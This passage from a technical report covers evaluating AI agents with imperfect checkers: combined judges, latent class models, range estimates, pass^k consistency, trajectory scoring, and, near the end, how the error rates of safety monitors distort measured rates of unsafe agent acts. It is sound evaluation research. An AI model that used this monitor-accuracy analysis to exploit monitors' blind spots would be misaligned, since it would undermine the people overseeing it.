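The "either passes" rule suits checkers that often reject good work, while the "both pass" rule suits checkers that often accept bad work. But the benefit of combining checkers depends on their making different mistakes. If the judge rejects every success that the suite rejects and accepts every failure that the suite accepts, "either passes" has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.90, which is worse than the suite alone.

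Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026), in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, give figures that show this effect on real verdicts. GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude-2 each classified 1,000 texts as toxic or not, and experts supplied the true labels. "Positive" here means toxic. The last two columns show what each model's own error rates would produce if the three models' mistakes were independent:

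| Rule for calling a text toxic | Sensitivity | Specificity | Sensitivity if independent | Specificity if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 does | 80% | 87% | – | – |
| At least one model does | 86% | 73% | 95% | 64% |
| At least two do | 68% | 89% | 67% | 95% |
| All three do | 26% | 96% | 18% | 99.7% |

Flagging a text when any of the three models called it toxic should have caught 95% of the toxic texts, but it caught only 86% because the models tended to miss the same ones. Majority voting was clearly less sensitive than GPT-4 alone and only slightly more specific, since the two weaker models could outvote GPT-4.

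Developers also use composites to test a new judge. The composite must then leave out that judge, as Umemneku Chikere and colleagues explain for medical tests, because otherwise the judge's agreement with itself would inflate its score.

A developer who combines several checkers still doesn't know the combination's error rates, so they can't correct the score it gives. Latent class models are designed to estimate those rates using only the checkers' verdicts.

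### Two checkers and two agents

A latent class model assumes that each attempt belongs to one of two hidden classes, success or failure, and that the class explains why the checkers tend to agree. Siu Hui and Stephen Walter showed in 1980 that researchers can estimate the error rates of two diagnostic tests, and how common the disease is, by giving both tests to two populations with different rates of the disease. Here, the tests are checkers, and the populations are attempts by two agents with different success rates.

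Suppose the test suite again has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95, and a different judge has 0.90 and 0.85. The weaker agent succeeds in 30% of its attempts and the stronger one in 70%. Each attempt gets one of four pairs of verdicts:

| Suite / judge | Weaker agent | Stronger agent |
|---|---|---|
| pass / pass | 0.221 | 0.506 |
| pass / fail | 0.054 | 0.069 |
| fail / pass | 0.154 | 0.169 |
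| fail / fail | 0.571 | 0.256 |

For example, the weaker agent's pass/pass share is 0.3 × 0.80 × 0.90 from real successes plus 0.7 × 0.05 × 0.15 from real failures. The developer sees only the shares in the table. Each column adds up to 1, so it contains three independent numbers, and the two columns together contain six. There are also six unknowns: two success rates, two sensitivities and two specificities. The developer can solve for them in four steps.

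1. The suite passes 27.5% of the weaker agent's attempts and 57.5% of the stronger agent's. The judge passes 37.5% and 67.5%. Both pass rates rise by 30 points, so for each checker, Youden's index J times the true gap g between the agents is 0.30.
2. If the two verdicts were unrelated, both checkers would pass 0.275 × 0.375 = 10.3% of the weaker agent's attempts. They actually pass 22.1%, which is 11.8 points more. For the stronger agent, the excess is also 11.8 points. If the checkers' mistakes are independent, this excess comes only from the truth, and it equals θ(1 − θ) times the product of the two Youden's indices.
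3. Since the excess is the same for both agents, θ(1 − θ) is too, so the two success rates must add up to 1. They are (1 − g)/2 and (1 + g)/2. Substituting gives (1 − g²)/4 × (0.30/g)² = 0.118, so g² = 0.16. A gap of 0.4 means success rates of 30% and 70%, and a Youden's index of 0.75 for each checker.
4. The suite's pass rate for the weaker agent is (1 − Sp) + 0.75 × 0.3 = 0.275, which gives a specificity of 95% and therefore a sensitivity of 80%. The same calculation gives 85% and 90% for the judge.

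The equation g² = 0.16 has a second solution, g = −0.4. With g = −0.4, the weaker agent succeeds 70% of the time and the stronger one 30%, and the suite passes only 5% of successes but 80% of failures. This solution swaps the success and failure labels and fits the table equally well. The developer has to exclude it by assuming that a checker passes successes more often than failures, or Se + Sp > 1.

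*Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) uses the same condition for repeated verdicts from one language model. A judge can meet this condition even if it is wrong about most successes, for example if it passes 36% of successes and 5% of failures. Majority voting would need the judge to be right more than half the time about both successes and failures.

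The solution can be very imprecise when the sample is small. Spencer (2008), in *When Do Latent Class Models Overstate Accuracy for Binary Classifiers?*, describes an application to 411 American trials in which both the judge and the jury gave a verdict. The model treated burglary cases and car theft cases as the two populations. It estimated that judges would convict 0% of innocent defendants, with a standard error of 40 percentage points.

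### Three checkers and one agent

With a third checker, one agent is enough. Three verdicts have eight possible combinations, and the shares of tasks with each combination sum to one, so seven of the shares are independent. There are also seven unknowns: one success rate, three sensitivities and three specificities. Two checkers and one agent would give only three independent shares for five unknowns.

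In 1979, Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published the best-known method for combining several raters' verdicts. It starts with a rough guess about each case, such as the majority verdict, and estimates every rater's error rates from those guesses. It then uses the error rates to revise the guesses, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing much.

For exactly three checkers, Ameur and colleagues give a direct formula. Let c₁₂, c₁₃ and c₂₃ be the excess agreement between each pair, calculated as in step 2 above. Let T be the average product of the three verdicts' deviations from their own pass rates. Then

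θ(1 − θ) = 1/(r + 4), where r = T² / (c₁₂·c₁₃·c₂₃).

Suppose a third checker with a sensitivity of 0.70 and a specificity of 0.90 also judges the stronger agent. The three excesses are 0.118, 0.0945 and 0.0945, and T is −0.028. This gives r = 0.76 and θ(1 − θ) = 0.21, so the success rate is either 30% or 70%. Because T is negative, the rate is above half, so it is 70%. This formula also assumes that every checker passes successes more often than failures.

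All the answers in these examples are exactly right without any human labels, but only because the examples meet the models' assumptions exactly.

### If accuracy differs between agents

The Hui–Walter method assumes that each checker has the same error rates for both agents. The evidence on long trajectories and near misses gives good reason to doubt this. The method works best when the agents' success rates are far apart, but such agents are also the most likely to succeed and fail in different ways, which can change a checker's error rates. Splitting one agent's tasks into an easy group and a hard group raises the same problem.

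Some violations can be detected because they produce impossible estimates. If the judge's sensitivity in the example were 90% for the weaker agent but 70% for the stronger one, solving the equations would give the test suite a specificity of 115%.

Differences in error rates between agents can go undetected. Suppose the judge's specificity falls from 85% to 75% for the stronger agent, because more of that agent's failures are near misses. The agents' estimated success rates are then 32% and 75% instead of 30% and 70%, but every estimate is still a possible value. With two agents, the method uses all six shares to make its estimates, so none are left to test the fit. A third agent adds three shares and only one unknown, and the two spare shares can reveal that the error rates differ.

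### If checkers share mistakes

The other assumption is conditional independence. Cerullo, Pinkney and colleagues (2025) say in *Latent class multivariate probit and latent trait models for evaluating test accuracy* that clinicians rarely, if ever, think this assumption holds for medical tests. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) lists shared training data, similar architectures and reused prompt templates as reasons to doubt it for AI judges. A test suite and an AI judge can also make the same mistakes if both rely on the same faulty reference.

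In the example with two agents, the suite and the judge both reject 2% of real successes and both pass 0.75% of real failures. Suppose these figures are 6% and 3%, while each checker's own error rates stay the same. The Hui–Walter equations then give:

| | True value | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Suite's sensitivity | 80% | 85% |
| Suite's specificity | 95% | 98% |
| Judge's sensitivity | 90% | 95% |
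| Judge's specificity | 85% | 88% |
| Weaker agent's success rate | 30% | 31% |
| Stronger agent's success rate | 70% | 67% |

The estimates overstate both checkers' accuracy because the model counts their shared mistakes as evidence that they are right. No amount of data would reveal this, since the true values and the estimates predict the same shares.

A third agent doesn't help here. If the checkers behave the same way for every agent, each agent's shares are a mixture of the same two patterns, one for successes and one for failures, so the wrong solution fits the third agent's shares perfectly too.

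Paul Albert and Lori Dodd warned in 2004 that a latent class model that assumes the wrong dependence between tests gives biased estimates of their error rates. Models can allow for dependence, but Umemneku Chikere and colleagues note that models with different dependence structures can fit the same data well and still give different sensitivities and specificities. A good fit is therefore weak evidence that a model is right.

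The toxicity verdicts show how large the error can be. Applying the formula for three checkers to the shares that Chen and colleagues publish gives these results:

| | Estimated from agreement | Measured with expert labels |
|---|---|---|
| Share of toxic texts | 51% | 65% |
| GPT-4, sensitivity / specificity | 97% / 87% | 80% / 87% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, sensitivity / specificity | 87% / 92% | 66% / 85% |
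| Claude-2, sensitivity / specificity | 43% / 89% | 35% / 86% |

All seven estimates are possible values, and together they reproduce the models' verdicts, so a developer without expert labels would have no warning that anything was wrong. GPT-4's uncorrected figure, 56%, is closer to the truth than the latent class estimate.

Cerullo and colleagues studied the same problem in simulations with five medical tests and a prevalence of 20%. In one scenario, the tests had sensitivities of 55% to 70%, and some pairs of tests were strongly correlated among diseased patients. The table gives the typical error in sensitivity plus the typical error in specificity, in percentage points. Where a model has a range, it covers different starting assumptions, or priors:

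| Model | 300 patients | 3,000 patients |
|---|---|---|
| Tests are independent | 12.2 | 9.3 |
| Correlations follow a restricted pattern | 11.1–12.4 | 13.3–13.7 |
| Correlations can take any pattern, best prior | 8.8 | 4.2 |

With 3,000 patients, the independence model's 95% intervals for sensitivity contained the true value only 29% of the time. The restricted model, called a latent trait model, did even worse, and its error grew with more data. It uses five numbers to describe ten correlations, so a larger sample only narrowed its estimates around the wrong pattern.

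The flexible model's results are encouraging, but they relied partly on outside information about the first test, in the form of a prior that placed its sensitivity roughly between 43% and 90% and its specificity above 91%. When the tests were independent, the simple model did as well as any other. The best choice of model therefore depends on whether the tests are independent, which may not be clear from their verdicts.

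### How much agreement among AI judges is worth

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured shared mistakes in a panel of nine language models from seven families. The main task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The reference label was the majority choice of 100 people. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If their mistakes had been independent, fewer than one such item would be expected.

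If k judges' errors have an average correlation of φ, they are worth about

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent votes. With k = 9 and φ = 0.39, that is 2.2. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise it above 1/0.39, or about 2.6.

The nine-model panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model and about 94% for a simulated panel whose models made independent mistakes. All nine models gave the same answer on 319 items, and 9% of those answers were wrong. Dawid–Skene and accuracy-weighted voting closed at most 11% of the gap between the real and simulated panels, even when they had the correct labels.

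The items were short sentences, not agent trajectories, and a third of them came from the ones people disagreed on most. Some of the shared "errors" may therefore be reasonable readings that a minority of people also chose. But difficulty, measured by human disagreement, explained only 7% to 14% of the gap on this dataset.

Ameur and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of three judges of agent trajectories. Among attempts of similar length with the same true outcome, dependence between judges ranged from 0.41 to 0.70, where zero means independence. Two of the three judges used the same underlying model.

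In Ameur and colleagues' simulations, the estimate from three judges had an average error of 0.9 points when the judges' mistakes were nearly independent and 3.4 points when dependence reached 0.23. That level of dependence is well below the real figures, if the two scales are comparable. A random human audit of 10% of attempts kept the error between 0.6 and 1.0 points at every level of dependence tested. They recommend using the audit by default and the panel of judges to check how much the result depends on assumptions.

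### Reporting a range

When the data aren't enough to determine a single success rate, a developer can report every rate consistent with the data and credible assumptions. Economists call this partial identification.

Chen and colleagues prove that if the judges' mistakes can depend on each other in any way, and nobody knows anything about their accuracy, the true success rate could be anywhere from 0% to 100%. This is because any set of verdicts could come from judges that treat successes and failures exactly alike, and such verdicts contain no information about the success rate. Adding judges doesn't narrow the range. Assuming that judges are at least as likely to pass a success as a failure doesn't narrow it either, because they could still be equally likely to pass both.

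The range narrows once the developer can defend minimum values for a checker's accuracy. Suppose its sensitivity is at least a and its specificity is at least b, and it passes a share p of the attempts. At least aθ of all attempts are then successes that passed, so θ can't exceed p/a. Similarly, at least b(1 − θ) are failures that the checker rejected, and this can't exceed 1 − p. Together these give

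(p + b − 1)/b ≤ θ ≤ p/a,

with 0% and 100% as the outer limits. If there are several checkers, each gives its own range, and the true rate must lie in all of them.

In the example with two agents, suppose the developer is confident only that the suite's sensitivity is at least 75% and its specificity at least 90%, and that the judge's are at least 85% and 80%:

| | Range from the suite | Range from the judge | Values in both |
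|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker agent (truly 30%) | 19–37% | 22–44% | 22–37% |
| Stronger agent (truly 70%) | 53–77% | 59–79% | 59–77% |

The final ranges are 15 and 17 points wide but don't overlap, so with enough attempts, the developer can conclude that the second agent is better even if the two checkers share mistakes. This conclusion requires the minimum values to hold for both agents.

On the toxicity data, this method gave a range of 49.7% to 70.7%, which contains the true 65%. GPT-4 alone determined both ends, so the other two models did not narrow the range. When Chen and colleagues replaced the measured accuracies with cautious lower limits, the range widened to 46.8% to 74.4%. This method uses less information than the Rogan–Gladen formula, which would give 65% here, because it treats the measured sensitivity and specificity only as minimums.

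The range also depends on which records the developer keeps. If the developer had recorded only how many models called each text toxic, the range would have been 34.8% to 73.1%. For a further 28,194 texts, only these counts survived, and the range was 55.4% to 100%. Benchmark developers who use several judges should therefore store each judge's verdict separately.

A compromise is to assume a limit on how strongly the judges' mistakes depend on each other. In one simulated example from Ameur and colleagues, the true success rate was 52.5%, and assuming independence gave an estimate of 50.2%. Allowing as much dependence as the simulation contained gave a range of 41.3% to 59.7%, and allowing half as much gave 45.7% to 54.7%. Developers can't work out the right limit from the three judges' verdicts, so they have to base it on human labels or separate tests of the judges, or fix a value in advance.

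### What the checkers agree about

A latent class model splits the attempts into the two hidden groups that best explain the checkers' agreement. Treating one of those groups as the successful attempts is a further assumption.

Suppose an agent succeeds in 70% of its attempts, but a tenth of those successes use a valid method that the reference doesn't allow. Three judges use this reference and treat those attempts like any other failure. Even if their mistakes are otherwise independent, a latent class model will fit their verdicts perfectly and estimate a success rate of 63%, because the hidden class is "matches the reference". Adding a fourth judge with the same reference would make the estimate more precise but wouldn't correct it.

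Building on a 1988 result by John Uebersax, Spencer explains why such a mismatch usually makes checkers look too accurate. Suppose a checker passes 80% of the attempts in the hidden success class and 5% of those in the hidden failure class, so the model's estimate of the false-positive rate is 5%. If a tenth of the real failures belong to the hidden success class, the checker passes 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 80% = 12.5% of real failures. The true rate is a weighted average of the model's estimate and a much higher number, so it can't be below the estimate. This argument holds only if the checker's verdict depends on nothing but the hidden class. If the verdict also depends on something else, such as the case's difficulty, the model's estimate can instead be too high.

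Spencer cites a study of three hearing tests on 666 people for whom a gold standard was also available:

| Test | Sensitivity, model | Sensitivity, gold standard | Specificity, model | Specificity, gold standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84.1% | 66.4% | 87.1% | 59.9% |
| 2 | 76.2% | 62.5% | 86.7% | 64.0% |
| 3 | 89.8% | 75.1% | 68.8% | 46.3% |

The model overstated every figure by 14 to 27 points. It also estimated the prevalence of hearing impairment at 54%, compared with 42% by the gold standard.

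In another study, researchers asked 954 University of Maryland graduates in three different ways whether they had ever received a failing or near-failing grade. The first question missed 2% of those who had, according to the model, but 26% according to the registrar's records. Graduates who forget or hide a bad grade probably do so whatever the wording, so the hidden class was closer to "admits to a bad grade" than to "received one". Similarly, if AI judges all rely on an agent's own final message, the hidden class might be "claims to have succeeded".

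Sometimes people haven't agreed on what the true class should be. In the trial study, a defendant may have committed the crime although the prosecution didn't prove it. The correct verdict is "guilty" if the question is what happened and "not guilty" if the question is whether the evidence met the legal standard. Agent developers face a similar choice when an agent gives a guest the right refund without checking the guest's identity. If some checkers look at the outcome and others at the procedure, the model's estimates will be a compromise between two definitions of success.

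Other tasks have no single right verdict, even under an agreed definition. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) call a rating task indeterminate if more than one rating can be correct, for example when the instructions are ambiguous or competent raters disagree for principled reasons. Whether a reply is helpful may depend on how much detail the reader wants, and whether a comment is toxic may depend on the culture.

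Evaluators usually make each rater choose one answer, which hides the difference between an error and a reasonable alternative. Suppose 100 raters all consider both "yes" and "no" acceptable labels for a reply, but 90 of them choose "no" when they must pick one. The majority label is "no", so a judge that answers "yes" is marked wrong even though every rater would accept its answer. A latent class model would also count the ten "yes" votes as rater errors.

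Guerdan and colleagues propose letting raters select every answer they find reasonable, or adding a "maybe" option. They tested five commercial language models as judges of toxicity and compared ways of choosing the best one. The judge chosen by the usual method performed 34% worse than the one chosen after allowing for several reasonable answers. People and models can resolve the same ambiguity differently when forced to pick one answer, so their agreement is a poor guide to whether a judge's answers are reasonable.

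Quality can also be a matter of degree. *AGORA* (2026), which studies ways of combining AI judges' ratings, points out that Dawid–Skene is the wrong model for continuous quality because it sorts items into a few fixed classes. For instance, the maintainers who reviewed patches for METR were placing a cut-off on a scale from unusable to excellent, and another maintainer might reasonably place it elsewhere.

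A developer can report this kind of disagreement as a range. Suppose raters who may give a reply more than one verdict find that 60 of an agent's 100 replies are clearly acceptable, 20 are clearly not, and 20 could reasonably go either way. The success rate is then between 60% and 80%, depending on how the developer counts the last group. Better judges or more labels wouldn't narrow this range, but a more precise rubric might.

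## Measuring consistency across steps and repeated runs

A hotel that lets an agent handle cancellations needs it to be reliable as well as good on average. Reliability here means doing a task correctly every time. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) defines the word more broadly, to include coping with disturbances, failing predictably and limiting harm.

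The usual measure of consistency is pass^k, the chance that all k runs of a task succeed, averaged over the tasks. Yao and colleagues introduced it with τ-bench. If an agent succeeds on a task with probability θ and the runs are independent, pass^k for that task is θᵏ. By contrast, pass@k is the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds.

To estimate pass^k, a developer runs each task n times, counts the c successes, and works out what share of all possible groups of k runs contain only successes:

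pass^k = average over tasks of C(c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. If an agent passes 9 of 10 runs, only 9 of the 45 possible groups of eight leave out the failed run, so the estimate is 20%. The shortcut 0.9⁸ gives 43%. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, show that this shortcut is too high on average.

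Pass^8, the chance that an agent passes a task in all eight runs, has to be calculated for each task before averaging over tasks. GPT-4o passed about 61% of τ-bench's retail tasks in single runs. If it had a 61% chance on every task, its pass^8 would be 2%. Yao and colleagues measured just under 25%, because GPT-4o passed some tasks nearly every time and others rarely.

Newer models show the same drop. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, ran 18 models 20 times on each of 507 business tasks in the Thinkingbox benchmark:

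| Model | Single run | At least one of 20 | All 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | – | 47.5% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | – | 17.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 89.4% | 10.9% |

Claude's lead over Kimi is 9 points on a single run and 30 points on pass^20, which requires all 20 runs to pass. But pass^20 is very sensitive to checker errors. With n and k both 20, one wrong rejection changes a task's result from 100% to 0%.

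### Random rejections and broken tasks

Suppose an agent has a 95% chance of success on every task, so its true pass^8 is 0.95⁸, or 66%. One checker rejects 5% of successes at random. Another always rejects on 5% of tasks, perhaps because the reference answer is wrong, and makes no errors on the rest. Both give a single-run score of 90% but very different values of pass^k. The last column shows a benchmark on which 5% of tasks always pass.

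| k | True value | 5% of successes rejected at random | 5% of tasks always reject | 5% of tasks always pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 90% | 90% | 95% |
| 4 | 81% | 66% | 77% | 82% |
| 8 | 66% | 44% | 63% | 68% |
| 20 | 36% | 13% | 34% | 39% |

A checker that rejects correct runs at random can do so in any of the k runs, and one rejection is enough to fail the task. If it never passes a failed run, the measured pass^k is the true pass^k multiplied by Seᵏ, where Se is the probability that it accepts a correct run. Broken tasks lower pass^k by the same factor for every k, provided they are no easier or harder than the rest. The misclassification equation can predict a single-run score from average error rates alone, but pass^k also depends on how the errors are spread over tasks.

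This makes pass^k hard to correct. A developer who knows only that the sensitivity is 95% might assume random errors and divide the observed value by 0.95⁸. If broken tasks caused the errors instead, this would turn the observed 63% into 95%, when the true value is 66%. A calibration set with one labelled run per task can't distinguish the two cases. The developer needs labels for several runs of the same task.

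A deterministic checker can still make errors that vary from run to run. The strict trajectory matcher in the hotel example always gives the same verdict on the same trajectory. But if the agent reads the policy first in some runs and finds the booking first in others, the matcher will pass some of its successes and reject the rest. A reliable agent can therefore look inconsistent because the reference is incomplete.

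The Thinkingbox results limit how large both kinds of error can be. If its checks rejected successes at random, at the same rate on every task, even a perfect agent would pass all 20 runs on only a fraction Se²⁰ of the tasks, where Se is the checks' sensitivity. Claude passed all 20 runs on 47.5% of the tasks, which would require a sensitivity of at least 96%. Qwen passed 89.4% of the tasks at least once, so the checks can reject every attempt on at most about 11% of the tasks.

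Repeated runs also help find broken tasks. While building τ-bench, Yao and colleagues ran every retail task more than 40 times with GPT-4 Turbo and inspected those with few or no successes. In a separate check of 40 failed GPT-4o attempts, they traced four to typos or ambiguities in the instructions for the simulated customer.

Running a broken task more often doesn't average out its defect, nor does it replace testing more tasks. In a simulation of 20 tasks with 20 runs each, Milletarì and Kundu estimated a standard error of 7.3 points for the mean success rate. Treating the 400 runs as independent gave 2.5 points because it ignored the uncertainty from using only 20 tasks.

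### Checks that always pass

In the table, tasks that always pass add two or three points to pass^k, but they matter much more for a weak agent. Suppose an agent has a 50% chance on every task, so its true pass^8 is 0.4%. If a tenth of the tasks always pass, its single-run score rises to 55% and its pass^8 to 10.4%, about 27 times the true value. A checker that passed a tenth of failures at random would also give a single-run score of 55%, but a pass^8 of 0.8%.

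In the extreme case, an agent that does nothing passes 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks. Since it does the same thing in every run, its pass^8 is also 38%, while GPT-4o's can't exceed its single-run score of 35%. To find such checks, a developer can look for tasks that even weak agents pass every time.

Both kinds of broken task raise some measures of consistency. Rabanser and colleagues give each task an outcome consistency of (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that pass. An agent that always fails a task scores 1, because they want to measure consistency separately from ability. The agent with a 95% chance of success on every task has a true outcome consistency of 0.81. If the grader randomly rejects 5% of successes, the measured value falls to 0.65, but if 5% of tasks reject every run, it rises to 0.82.

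### The LiveMCPBench reruns

Vaghasiya and colleagues ran LiveMCPBench 23 times with the same agent setup and the same 95 tasks. Scores ranged from 57.9% (55 passes) to 76.8% (73 passes), with a mean of 69.4% and a standard deviation of 5.4 points. A developer who ran the benchmark once before and once after changing an agent could easily mistake this variation for progress.

In each rerun, the agent attempted every task again, and the scoring software then called a language model twice per task, first to list key points from the task description and then to judge the trajectory against that list. The benchmark also has human-written steps, but the software uses them only if the first call fails. If a task passed in one rerun and failed in the next, the cause could therefore be a different trajectory, a stricter list or a different verdict on a borderline case.

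If the 95 verdicts in a run were independent, the standard deviation of the score would be at most 4.7 points, and it would be that high only if every task had the same 69.4% chance of passing. The observed standard deviation of 5.4 points could exceed this limit by chance, but it suggests that most verdicts were quite unpredictable, or that something like a tool outage affected many tasks in the same run.

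Scores also vary on benchmarks with a fixed test suite. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), single-run scores on SWE-bench Verified varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points, much less than on LiveMCPBench. The difference is weak evidence about AI judges, because SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks and LiveMCPBench has 95, which alone would make random variation less than half as large on SWE-bench Verified.

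Vaghasiya and colleagues point out that repeatedly rescoring saved trajectories would isolate the judge's share of the variation. For example, two agents could each pass 90% of runs and therefore have a pass^8 of 43%. One always succeeds, but its judge rejects a tenth of its successes at random. The other fails a tenth of the time, and its judge makes no errors. Running the agents again wouldn't distinguish them, but rescoring their saved trajectories would, because only the first agent's verdicts would change.

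For LiveMCPBench, a developer could first rescore each trajectory with the same list of key points to see how much the verdicts vary. Rescoring with a new list each time would add the variation from the lists. Any remaining variation between trajectories for the same task would come from the agent and its environment.

Some evaluations already use parts of this design. *AssetOpsBench* (2025), a benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks, runs its judge five times on each trajectory and averages the results. Wang and colleagues had one AI judge apply two success rules to the same saved records, so any difference had to come from the judging. By contrast, *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) uses the intraclass correlation, the share of total variation that comes from differences between tasks. A low value can mean that the agent or the judge is inconsistent.

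Rescoring measures only whether a judge is stable. A judge that makes the same mistake every time will get a perfect stability score, so the developer still needs trusted labels for some of the trajectories.

### When a scoring rule makes recovery impossible

Consistency also matters within a run, because one wrong step can spoil the steps after it. *Invocation-Level Reliability of Tool-Using Agents* (Noorain, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) studied this with chains of up to eight tool calls. Each tool turns one number into another using a hidden formula, and the agent has to choose the next tool based on whether the current number is even or odd.

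Each model was scored in two conditions. In the first, it was given all the correct earlier steps, and in the second, it continued from its own. On chains of six calls, Llama 3.1 8B got 57% of steps right in the first condition and 18% in the second, so its own earlier mistakes reduced its accuracy by about 69%. For ALLaM 2 7B, another small model, the reduction was 68%.

Noorain and colleagues then tried to estimate how badly a mistake harms later steps and how often a model recovers. Exact matching to the reference trajectory made both estimates impossible. None of the 869 steps taken after a mistake matched the reference, and in the 580 cases where another step followed a wrong one, the model never returned to the reference trajectory.

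For example, suppose the current number is 12. The agent should call the "even" tool, which would return 40, but it calls the "odd" tool by mistake and gets 71. Since 71 is odd, the agent then correctly calls the "odd" tool with 71. However, the reference requires a call to the "even" tool with 40, which the agent has never seen and can't calculate because the formulas are hidden.

After a mistake, a model can match the reference again only by coincidence, with a chance of about 1 in 100,000 per step. Noorain and colleagues would therefore expect 0.006 returns in 580 opportunities, so observing none is no evidence about whether the models correct themselves. A model that corrects itself 20% of the time would produce the same data as one that never does. The scoring rule also fixes the measured severity, the share of a model's accuracy that is lost after a mistake, at 100%. When they fitted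 a statistical model anyway, it estimated the severity as 92% for one AI model and 73% for the other, and all the standard checks of the fit looked good.

They fix this by crediting any call that correctly continues from the number the agent actually has. In the example, calling the "odd" tool with 71 would count as correct. They rescored stored outputs under this rule, without rerunning any model. The severity fell from 100% to 15% for Llama (89% interval 2% to 27%) and 32% for ALLaM (89% interval 7% to 50%). Steps before any mistake got the same scores under both rules, as expected.

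The drawbacks of the new rule are that a call no longer has one right answer, results are harder to compare across systems, and an agent can score well without completing the task. The rule also doesn't measure whether an agent recovers and reaches the correct final result, which is nearly impossible in these tasks. Continuing correctly was easy here because the agent only had to copy a number it had just seen and choose between two tools. ALLaM's choices tended to go against the even-or-odd rule.

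Noorain and colleagues argue that the problem affects any scoring against a fixed trajectory whose values the agent can't reconstruct. In many ordinary tasks, though, the agent can recover from a mistake. A hotel agent that opens the wrong booking can search again, find H-204 and make the remaining calls with the right values. Strict matching of the whole sequence would still fail it for the extra calls, even though it had recovered, while a check of the final database would pass it.

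*Prefix Executability* (Rezaeian, Sun and colleagues, 2026) measures recovery without a reference trajectory. The software replays an agent's calls in order and finds the first one that can't be executed, for instance because it uses an identifier that doesn't exist yet. The recovery rate is the share of runs with such an error that still succeed.

In one condition on BFCL, GPT-5.4 followed an unchecked plan and succeeded on 188 of 200 tasks, but only 94 runs were free of execution errors. If the benchmark's verdicts are right, at least 94 of the other 106 runs must have recovered from their errors. Exact matching would have hidden these recoveries. However, counting execution errors misses wrong actions that execute successfully, such as cancelling the wrong booking.

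### Does leaving the usual path cause failure?

Lee (2026) argues in *Capable but Unreliable* that agents often fail because they drift away from the usual way of doing a task, which is a reason to examine the steps they take. Lee used records from Toolathlon, a benchmark in which 22 models attempted 108 tasks three times each. In 515 of 2,286 model-task pairs (22.5%), the model succeeded on some runs and failed on others. Comparing runs within these pairs rules out differences in model ability or task difficulty as explanations for the mixed results.

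Lee defined the usual path as the set of tools that appear in more than half of the successful runs, excluding runs by models from the same family as the one under study. Adherence is the number of tools shared by a run and this set, divided by the number that appear in either. Across the 488 pairs with enough data, adherence was 0.060 higher in successful runs than in failed ones, with a 95% interval of 0.043 to 0.077. The result held in several checks, including one that controlled for run length.

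The difference appeared late in the runs. Halfway through, successful and failed runs were about equally close to the usual path. After a call to an unusual tool, the next call was 22.7 percentage points more likely to be unusual. Lee interprets this as gradual, self-reinforcing drift. He estimates that taking the third of runs that adhered least to the usual path and restarting them three-quarters of the way through would raise their success rate by 8.8 percentage points.

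The comparison within pairs is a clever use of existing data, but it doesn't establish that drift causes failure. A tool error could make an agent both try unusual tools and fail, and Lee acknowledges that the study can't rule this out. Failure can also lower adherence directly. In Lee's example, the usual path is to fetch data, write a file and declare the task done. The failed run scored low on adherence because it never wrote the file, which the task required. This would also explain why the difference appears only towards the end. The 8.8 points come from a calculation that assumes drift is the cause, not from an experiment.

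Errors in Toolathlon's automated checks could also contribute. If the checks reject some valid but unusual solutions, those runs count as failures with low adherence and are left out of the usual path, which is built only from runs that passed. Random errors would also create false pairs of passing and failing runs. A checker that rejects 5% of successes at random would give mixed results in 14% of cases where a model really succeeded all three times.

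Even if Lee is right about the cause, the study gives little support to scoring agents against a recorded trajectory. The path it uses is an unordered set of tool names, without arguments, drawn from many successful runs, and measures that accounted for order gave weaker results. The successful run was closer to the path in only 59.8% of pairs, so a scorer that relied on adherence would often choose the wrong run. When models succeeded all three times, their average adherence was 0.665, so even consistently successful agents often used other tools or skipped usual ones.

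Low adherence may still be a useful warning during a run, before anyone knows the outcome. A developer could test this by restarting a random half of the runs that trigger the warning and comparing the success rates of the two halves.

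## Measuring safety with imperfect references

Developers also need to know how often an agent does something it shouldn't, such as giving a guest's address to a stranger. For a monitor that looks for such cases, "positive" means an unsafe act. A false positive is a safe act that the monitor flagged, and a false negative is an unsafe act that it missed.

An incomplete reference makes an agent look worse on an ability test but safer on a safety test. If the reference for an ability test lists only one right way to do a task, an agent that uses another right way is marked wrong. If the reference for a safety test lists only one way to leak an address, the test misses leaks that happen in other ways.

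### When unsafe acts are rare

Suppose the hotel agent makes 10,000 attempts and 0.5% of them contain an unsafe act. A monitor with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 98% reads them all:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Safe | 199 | 9,751 | 9,950 |
| Total | 239 | 9,761 | 10,000 |

The monitor flags 2.4% of the attempts, almost five times the share that are unsafe. It flags only 2% of safe attempts, but there are 199 safe attempts for every unsafe one, so five in six of its alarms are false.

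The Rogan–Gladen estimator recovers the 0.5% if the developer knows both error rates exactly. A small mistake about specificity ruins the estimate:

| Assumed specificity | Corrected unsafe rate |
|---|---|
| 97.5% | −0.1% |
| 98.0% | 0.5% |
| 98.5% | 1.1% |
| 99.0% | 1.8% |

A mistake about sensitivity matters much less. Assuming a sensitivity of 60% or 90% instead of 80% gives a corrected rate of 0.7% or 0.4%. With 1,000 labelled safe attempts, uncertainty about specificity alone gives the corrected rate a standard error of about 0.6 points, which is larger than the rate. Reducing the standard error to 0.1 points would take more than 30,000 labels.
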